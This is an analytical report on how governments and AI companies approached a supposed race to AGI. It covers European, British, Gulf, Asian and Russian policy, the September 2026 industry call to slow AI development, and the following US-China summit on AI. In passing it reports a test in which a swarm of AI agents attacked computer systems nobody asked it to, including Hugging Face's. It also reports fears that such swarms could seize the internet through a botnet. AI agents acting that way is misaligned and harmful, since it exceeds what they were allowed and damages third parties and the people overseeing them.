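The Commission presented the package as a way to save companies money and make Europe more competitive. Competitiveness was only part of its stated reason for the delay. It also said that the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were not ready, and that some member states had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the rules. This was true, since the standards bodies had missed their 2025 deadline, but the Commission had other options, such as keeping the dates and enforcing the rules gently at first. Concern about competitiveness probably did a lot to change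 its mind between July and November.

The Commission's idea of competitiveness had little to do with AGI. The amendment postponed duties on things like software that sorts job applications, but kept the Act's separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, and the Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. A bloc that wanted to win a race to AGI would have relaxed them first. Keeping them does Europe fairly little harm, however, because most of the companies they affect are American.

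### Britain

When Keir Starmer, then prime minister, launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, he said Britain must "take action to win the global race". The plan itself was less ambitious. Its author, Matt Clifford, who had recommended Hogarth's essay to his readers seven years earlier, wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". His 50 recommendations included a twentyfold increase in public compute by 2030 and a new government unit to invest in and work with British AI companies.

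The government set up this Sovereign AI Unit in 2025 with up to £500 million. In his essay, Hogarth had complained that British public spending on AI was only about £500 million over several years, and had asked what would happen if it were closer to the defence budget, then £45 billion. The unit's budget shows that no government has taken up that suggestion. American technology companies promised in September 2025 to invest £31 billion in Britain, more than sixty times the unit's budget. Britain's largest public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips.

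Britain has had more influence on testing AI than on building it. In 2023 the government chose Hogarth to lead a taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. They said it would focus on dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Three days earlier Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit declaration, so critics suspected that ministers wanted to please the Trump administration.

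The new name is weak evidence that the British government believed it was in a race, because the institute continued to test frontier models and to study whether people could lose control of them. "Security" was also an easier word to defend in Washington, and British testers needed the cooperation of American companies.

Members of Parliament and peers have discussed superintelligence more directly than ministers have. By December 2025, more than 100 of them had backed a campaign by ControlAI for binding rules on the most powerful systems. The campaign's statement warned that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, compared its dangers with those of nuclear weapons. Labour had promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but the government had not introduced a bill by December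 2025.

Fewer than a tenth of the members of the two houses signed the statement, and Parliament as a whole had taken no position. The statement treats superintelligence as a danger no matter who builds it. A country that expects to come third or fourth in the race has an obvious reason to take this view, since it would bear the risks of superintelligence without owning it.

### The Gulf, South Korea, India and Russia

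Official aims in these countries range from world leadership to making AI useful at home:

| Country | Official aim | Funded or enacted policy |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Become a world leader in AI by 2031 | A campus of data centres in Abu Dhabi, eventually using 5 gigawatts |
| Saudi Arabia | Rank among the top 15 countries in AI by 2030 | A state-owned AI company, Humain, founded in 2025 |
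| South Korea | Become one of the top three AI powers | About 10 trillion won ($7 billion) for AI in the 2026 budget |
| India | "Making AI in India and making AI work for India" | The IndiaAI Mission, with 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years |
| Russia | Technological independence in AI | A national AI strategy, which Putin decreed in 2019 and revised in 2024 |

The Gulf states offer money and electricity in exchange for access to American technology. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a study for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, reports that the Abu Dhabi campus will host several American cloud companies and that Saudi Arabia is aiming for 1.8 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2030. It also says that Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Qatar committed about $2 trillion to AI-related investments when President Trump visited in May 2025, but this figure is misleading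 because the deals included aircraft and weapons.

The Gulf states buy much of their AI under conditions set by foreign companies and governments. The Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, and the region imports advanced chips under American export licences. Neither the United Arab Emirates nor Saudi Arabia acts as if it expects to reach AGI first. The head of the Saudi company Humain has said he wants it to be the world's third-largest AI provider, behind those of the United States and China.

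South Korea has wanted a high rank for longer. Hogarth records that in 2016 it promised $863 million for AI research, partly because DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten a Korean Go champion, and that in 2018 it aimed to reach the global top four by 2022. Its present programme seems to put sovereignty ahead of having the best model. In 2025 the government chose five teams to build a Korean foundation model, a general model that others can adapt, and set a target of 95% of the performance of the world's best. In January 2026 it dropped one of the five, the internet company Naver, whose model used a component from Alibaba's.

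India's mission is more modest. It gives researchers and start-ups cheap access to about 38,000 chips, fewer than the Chinese company Meituan says it used to train one model. It also pays Indian companies to build models that work well in Indian languages, which American and Chinese developers have less reason to do.

Russia shows that a dramatic statement can mean little. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". People who believe in a race to AGI have quoted him ever since, but they less often mention that he went on to say nobody should have a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge if it became the leader, as it did with nuclear technology.

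Putin's government has done little that fits the first remark. Its revised strategy aims for at least one exaflop (a billion billion operations a second) of supercomputing power by 2030, up from 0.073 in 2022. About 15,000 H100 chips could meet that target if it uses the 64-bit numbers usual for supercomputers, or about 1,000 if it uses 16-bit numbers. Sanctions since the invasion of Ukraine have made such chips hard to buy, so the low target may reflect what Russia can get more than what Putin wants. By November 2025 he was speaking mainly of sovereignty, and said Russia must have its own language models. Russia's armed forces have put AI into drones for use in Ukraine, so the country is a serious competitor in the military contest.

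### One race or two

Späth's study, written in cooperation with Austria's defence ministry, is subtitled "The Race That Isn't One". He argues that states are in two different contests. The United States and China compete for the best models, the most compute and the best researchers, and for them the loss from coming second grows over time. The contest for every other state is over the terms on which it depends on foreign suppliers.

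Späth reaches this conclusion by going through what a country needs to develop AI. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes an estimated 92% of the most advanced chips. One Dutch company, ASML, supplies almost all the machines that print their circuits. The United States has about three quarters of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU around 5%. Perhaps fewer than 1,000 people can build frontier models. No state outside the leading pair could control all of this, however much it spent, so it can only choose between forms of what he calls "managed dependency". A government can bargain when there are several suppliers, as with data centres, but when there is only one it has to accept the terms or go without.

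He doesn't think this is a disaster for smaller states, because open models have caught up with the best closed ones within three to six months. Most governments want AI for targeting, logistics, factories and public services, and a slightly older model is good enough for that. His best example is Ukraine, which has no frontier model, but more than 200 of its defence companies work on AI drones, some of which can lock onto a target after losing contact with the pilot. In April 2026 its army captured a Russian position using only unmanned machines. Ukraine also relies on software from the American company Palantir, which fits the argument about managed dependency.

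Späth is more convincing about these states than about the two leaders. If anyone can copy a leading model within six months, China can too, and it is unclear why second place should become steadily worse for China when it is bearable for everyone else. AI that sped up its own development could have that effect, but he doesn't argue that it will. He also doesn't test his claim against the two governments' actions, though China's limits on buying Nvidia's chips and the American decision to sell China the H200 both count against it.

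He admits that the catching-up is a recent trend that could stop. If developers found a way to prevent distillation, countries that had built their plans on open models would be stranded. That might happen sooner if China limits foreign access to its best models, as Chinese officials discussed doing in July 2026. Korea's insistence on training its own model would then look sensible, though it looks wasteful while good open models are free.

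### Whether sovereignty adds to a race

Sovereignty policies could make a race worse by adding competitors. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, adding teams usually increases the danger, but a third team that everyone knows is far behind has no effect, because the leader only has to stay ahead of the second. A European or Korean developer would have to get much closer to the frontier before it gave an American or Chinese one a reason to hurry.

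The money these governments spend matters more than the models they build. Governments that buy sovereign compute mostly buy it from Nvidia, which helps to pay for the next American chips. In the short run, these purchases could just as easily slow the leaders, because chip supply is limited and a chip that goes to Barcelona cannot go to OpenAI. Investment from the Gulf has a clearer effect. MGX, an Emirati state investment fund, is a partner in Stargate, the $500 billion project to build data centres for OpenAI, so the Emirates are helping to finance any race to AGI among American companies.

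Talk of a race has also weakened support for rules. Starmer and Macron both cited competition as a reason to move faster, and the EU postponed some of its requirements. A race to adopt AI was enough to prompt this, although neither Britain nor the EU was trying to build AGI first.

Hogarth hoped for the opposite effect. He thought if countries like Britain, Canada, Singapore and South Korea became stronger, they would have a say and could push the world towards treating AI as a public good. So far there is little sign of this. The policies in the table pay for national computers, companies and models, and none creates an AI system that several countries would own jointly. Von der Leyen's comparison with CERN came closest to that idea, but the gigafactories that followed are commercial data centres in which governments rent time.

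Europe's strongest bargaining position is ASML, since neither leader can make the most advanced chips without its machines. The Netherlands and its neighbours could in principle demand safety commitments in return for the machines, but so far ASML's monopoly has strengthened the American side of the contest. Späth writes that the machines contain American parts, and that Washington has used this to make the Dutch refuse export licences for China. The Netherlands also relies on the United States for its defence.

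These governments' options depend on what the United States and China do. AI Frontiers argues that if Washington and Beijing treated AI as a weapon, other advanced economies would have to choose a patron, make themselves hard to replace and prove that they could guard secrets. If the two leaders treated it as a product, other countries would need only enough income to buy it, and could deal with both. The hardest case would be if the United States withheld its models while China sold cheap ones, because a country that chose the Chinese models might later need the American ones for its security. A brief example came in June 2026, when the US government restricted access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

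The EU's rules for frontier models offer more of a way out of a race than its computing centres do, because they apply to the leading companies. A developer that wants to sell to 450 million Europeans has to assess its models' risks, no matter where it trained them. It could threaten to keep its best models out of Europe instead, and that threat is stronger if Europeans have no alternative. A sovereign model 95% as capable as the best ones would make the threat easier to resist, which may be the best argument for building one.

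## The September 2026 call for a slowdown and the US-China summit

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the AI industry to slow down, and the leaders of three rival companies backed him the same day. President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and Chinese officials accused Amodei of wanting to hold their country back. Less than two weeks later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on the risks of AI.

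For years technology companies had warned Washington about China, mostly to win money, contracts and lighter rules. In September 2026 their leaders were asking for limits on their own companies, but Trump still talked about an AI race.

### From May to September

The companies had changed their position over several months. In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) still called it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party, and described access to chips as the most important ingredient.

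By mid-July Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about Washington's role.

Later that month 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It said that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing that research. This is milder than asking for a slowdown, because it would only give the world the option of slowing down later. *Pacing the Frontier* explained that each company and each country was under pressure not to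 slow down alone, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

Altman, the head of OpenAI, told reporters that the company had helped word the statement and that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). White House officials had therefore heard the idea from him at least six weeks before Trump publicly rejected it.

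Two other events increased the alarm. During a test at OpenAI, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Then on 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". His first post had 172 million views, according to *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026).

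The next day, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described OpenAI as already asking for a slowdown. Amodei's essay followed three days later.

### Amodei's plan

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. He believed that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

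He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access, like that of its own employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. He warned that some of this would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.
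3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance.

He did not want companies to stop training models. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. In his view, researchers could learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two would be useful.

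Amodei wrote that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian countries, in passages quoted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026). He argued that if they slowed by more, Chinese projects would overtake them and could "militarily dominate democracies". To protect the lead, he wanted the US government to deny China advanced chips and chipmaking machines, stop distillation, and act against chip smuggling and China's use of data centres abroad, which the Commerce Department restricted two months later.

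This condition is hard to reconcile with the aim of gaining a year or two. If the American lead is six months, companies could slow down by six months at most, a quarter to half of the time he wanted. The rest would have to come from a longer lead or an agreement with China. Tighter chip controls might lengthen the lead, but they give China a reason to refuse an agreement. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 proposal to win first and then offer China a deal had the same weakness.

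Amodei's position still differs from that of someone racing to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a racing state to prioritize slowing its competitors and to avoid slowing itself. Amodei wanted to slow China, but he was willing to use up America's lead to work on safety.

### What the others endorsed

Elon Musk replied within about an hour, Altman after two and a half hours and Hassabis that evening. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, described the four biggest AI companies as putting safety ahead of growth, "even at a cost". Their leaders' posts, which Mok reproduces, promised less than that:

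| Leader | What he wrote | What he left open |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | Which parts of the essay he meant |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | He agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" | By how much, and on what terms |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction was correct, but "the details need working through" | Everything except an industry standards body, which he had already proposed |

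None of the three posts mentions China or chips, so they are no evidence that the other leaders accepted Amodei's condition. In their July statement, the employees did not ask for chip controls either.

Altman had done the most to act on his words. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed its Astra model the week before to strengthen safeguards, and that he had told employees the company was considering slowing down. He also said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, though companies delay going public for many reasons.

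### Trump's answer

On 13 September a reporter at Trump's golf resort in Ireland asked him whether the AI industry should slow down or be regulated. He said the United States was leading China, adding, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". According to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he accepted that some regulation was needed but gave no details. He blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising "things that won't happen", and suggested that winning would help with the risks.

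This is fairly good evidence that Trump's belief in a race does not depend on what the largest AI companies tell him. They had given him an easy opportunity to slow down, since he could have said the industry had asked for it. But he gave up nothing by making the remark, and he didn't say what winning meant. He was also defending data centres in an election year, when many communities were trying to block them. A race with China is a convenient reason to build them.

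Other politicians were more receptive to the companies. Mike Johnson, the Republican House speaker, wanted "some guardrails" as long as the United States did not lose its edge over China. Hakeem Jeffries, the top House Democrat, called for a slowdown and cited the chief executives. Senator Bernie Sanders thought their proposals were too weak and wanted Trump and Xi to negotiate a treaty to pause AI and ban superintelligence, according to Information Age's *Trump doubles down on AI amid calls for slowdown* (2026). Vice President JD Vance said AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*.

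Commentators were divided too. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought Trump was right. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but found the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asked how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. Trump's remark raises the same question, which he has not answered.

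### Beijing's answer

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times had already called the essay a "Cold War playbook". China's commerce ministry described it as further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony".

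Stan (2026) observed in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry was treating an executive's personal essay as if it were White House policy. Trump had rejected the essay's main proposal. Chinese officials may have misread the relationship between Anthropic and the US government, which had tried to ban the company's products in February. They may also have seen the essay as a chance to attack export controls.

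Chinese critics objected mostly to Amodei's condition. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told the Global Times that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told reporters that Beijing would ask what cooperation on safety could look like if Washington also restricted China's access to compute.

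This objection seems strong to me. Amodei was asking China to accept second place in a technology that he says could decide who dominates whom. He could reply that China would also suffer if an American company lost control of its AI, and so would gain from a slowdown even in second place. But China's leaders would still have to trust the United States to use its lead well.

Beijing's response is weak evidence of whether China is racing to AGI. A government in such a race would have welcomed an American slowdown, and might have encouraged it. But it would also have objected to losing chips, as would a government that only wanted to build up its industry.

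### Why the companies asked for a slowdown

Alarm is the simplest explanation, and it fits the timing. The swarm incident and the speed at which AI was contributing to AI research were both new. The July statement also shows that many people below chief executive level were worried. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Such estimates are subjective, as Mok notes, but people who hold them have a reason to want more time.

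The companies did not slow down much by themselves, however. Anthropic released a more capable model, Fable 5.2, eight weeks after the essay. This does not contradict Amodei, who had said that pacing did not mean halting progress, but it suggests that a leading company will rarely hold back much on its own.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, drew attention to Anthropic's commercial interests. The company was ahead of OpenAI, had just had two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to go public. A leading company benefits from an agreement that preserves the current order. This explains Amodei's position better than Altman's or Musk's, because a company that is behind has less reason to want such an agreement, though it might want the leader to wait while it catches up.

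The government's June restrictions on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI also gave the companies a reason to prefer known rules to sudden orders. Fortune (2026) suggested that these restrictions might also explain the careful wording of the July statement.

The companies all share another commercial motive. Each spends enormous sums to keep up with the others, and a joint slowdown would let them save money without falling behind. American antitrust law forbids competitors from making this kind of agreement if it leaves customers worse off.

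On 18 September a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The case may be hard to win on the public statements alone, because companies can lawfully follow each other's example. The subscribers would need evidence that the four companies had agreed on something. Mok wrote that the posts of 12 September "almost seem coordinated", but their timing could equally reflect four people responding to the most discussed essay of the day.

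The lawsuit shows why Amodei's second step depends on Washington. He asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Government inaction can therefore keep American companies racing each other, whether or not the government believes it is in a race with China.

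The companies repeated their appeal at the start of December. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day. Amodei now wanted compulsory risk assessments and audits. He also wanted a 60-to-90-day pause before a company could use a new model to develop the next one, and suggested that the government be able to block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

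This pause would slow a race to AGI far more than the testing order that Trump postponed in May. That order would have delayed only a model's release to customers, while Amodei's pause would delay a company's use of the model in its own research. If a company builds a new model every six months, waiting 60 to 90 days before using each one would lengthen that cycle by a third to a half, unless engineers could do much of the work with older models in the meantime.

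David Sacks, who had helped to stop the signing in May, called the plan regulatory capture, the term for companies shaping rules to suit themselves and burden their competitors. His objection has some force against audits and resident evaluators, which a rich company can afford more easily than a new one. It is weaker against the pause, because the company with the best model loses most when it cannot use that model to build the next one, and Anthropic would clearly have lost out in December.

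The remaining explanation is that the companies want to slow down only if China is held back. This is Amodei's stated position, and it is consistent with what he has argued since 2024. He could be sincerely alarmed by both AI and China. There is much less evidence about the others. Alarm probably explains why they spoke when they did, and their interests help explain why they favoured rules for the whole industry over larger sacrifices of their own.

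The companies still used China as an argument. Anthropic used it to ask for export controls, as before, and now also to decide how far American companies could safely slow down.

### Earlier talks between the two governments

American and Chinese officials had been discussing AI, on and off, for more than two years before the summit. In November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start talks, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, one of the officials behind the chip controls, helped lead the American delegation. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before the Biden administration left office.

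Biden and Xi made one substantive pledge in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make, since neither government is known to have wanted to hand that decision to a machine. It limits only one military use of AI and includes no way to verify compliance.

Trump and Xi agreed on new AI safety talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Former officials interviewed for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) said such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. By early September, Reuters was reporting that the two sides might cooperate to monitor AI-directed cyberattacks and encourage American and Chinese companies to share information and police themselves.

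Officials discussed AI again during trade negotiations on the weekend before the summit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive", a common diplomatic phrase. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, concentrated on setting up a channel for AI emergencies. He evidently thought this was compatible with trying to beat China, as he had said that same month that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter".

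### What the summit produced

Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 and 25 September. Xi called for people to keep control of AI, which is in line with the Lima pledge and with China's earlier proposals on AI governance. The governments then published separate accounts of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com (2026), quotes both:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
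|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Emergency channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House and Chinese accounts differ mainly in vocabulary. The White House said both leaders had agreed to replace the term AI, but the Chinese text on the dialogue still used it. Another difference is that the White House's wording would have allowed an exchange before November.

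Trump chose the new term, superintelligence, because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). He said all American government documents would use it. References to superintelligence in those documents will therefore rise sharply after September 2026, but most of the increase will reflect only the change in terminology.

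The emergency channel is the most practical result. If a swarm of agents escaped from an American company and broke into Chinese networks, the Chinese government would have trouble telling the accident from an attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to tell the other. A government might also be slow to admit an accident that revealed what its companies could do.

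AI was one of many issues the leaders dealt with, along with rare earths, Iran, Chinese purchases of American coal, and tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. CBS News reported that they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Neither government's account of the AI agreement includes limits on what companies may build or anything close to the treaty Sanders wanted.

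### Whether the dialogue had met by December

The phrase "next exchange" in both accounts implies an earlier one, most likely the talks on the weekend before the summit. If those talks were the first exchange, the dialogue had met once before the presidents announced it, and its main result was the agreement to continue and set up the channel.

After the summit, China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that in early October, experts at the Brookings Institution in Washington were still discussing practical ways to run it. The Korea Times expected the next exchange to coincide with a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in November, when China was to host a summit of Pacific economies.

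By 5 December there was no clear public sign that the November exchange had happened or that the emergency channel was working, though officials may have met without announcing it. Also in November, Washington stopped Chinese companies from freely renting American chips abroad.

### Whether talks count against a race

Rivals in an arms race often talk to each other. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and banned most nuclear tests the same summer. The Soviet stockpile then grew from about 4,000 warheads to about 40,000 by the mid-1980s. Both governments wanted to avoid an accidental war while still winning the race, or at least not losing it.

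Two governments racing to AGI would want to talk, because each would want to know how far the other had got and would fear that the other might mistake an accident for an attack. Two governments competing only for markets would also want an emergency channel, because runaway software can damage banks and power grids whoever is ahead. The summit's agreement on AI is about as likely in either case, so it is very weak evidence for or against a race to AGI.

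An agreement that required either government to give up its chance to win such a race would be much better evidence. Accepting inspectors in its data centres, or promising not to let AI systems do AI research beyond a certain level, would have meant doing that. Shultz reports that Amodei, in an interview after his essay, said the United States and China could probably agree to ban the use of AI to make biological weapons. Such a narrow ban would be weaker evidence, because neither government would lose much in any of the three contests by signing it.

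How the two governments negotiated is slightly more informative. Officials discussed AI alongside trade, and the presidents announced the AI dialogue in the same document as coal imports. If they had believed that AI would soon decide which country dominated the other, they would probably have negotiated over it separately. But the Treasury runs much of Washington's business with Beijing, and officials may have used the trade talks simply because they were already scheduled.

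Talks could still make a race less likely, even if they don't show that there isn't one. Each government acts partly on guesses about the other, and a wrong guess about Germany helped drive the American effort to build an atomic bomb. Chinese officials could explain in the dialogue what they mean by general AI, and American officials could explain what Trump means by winning. But neither side would have much reason to believe the other without a way to check. The United States and the Soviet Union took nine years after setting up their hotline to agree on their first missile limits, even though they could count missile silos from space.
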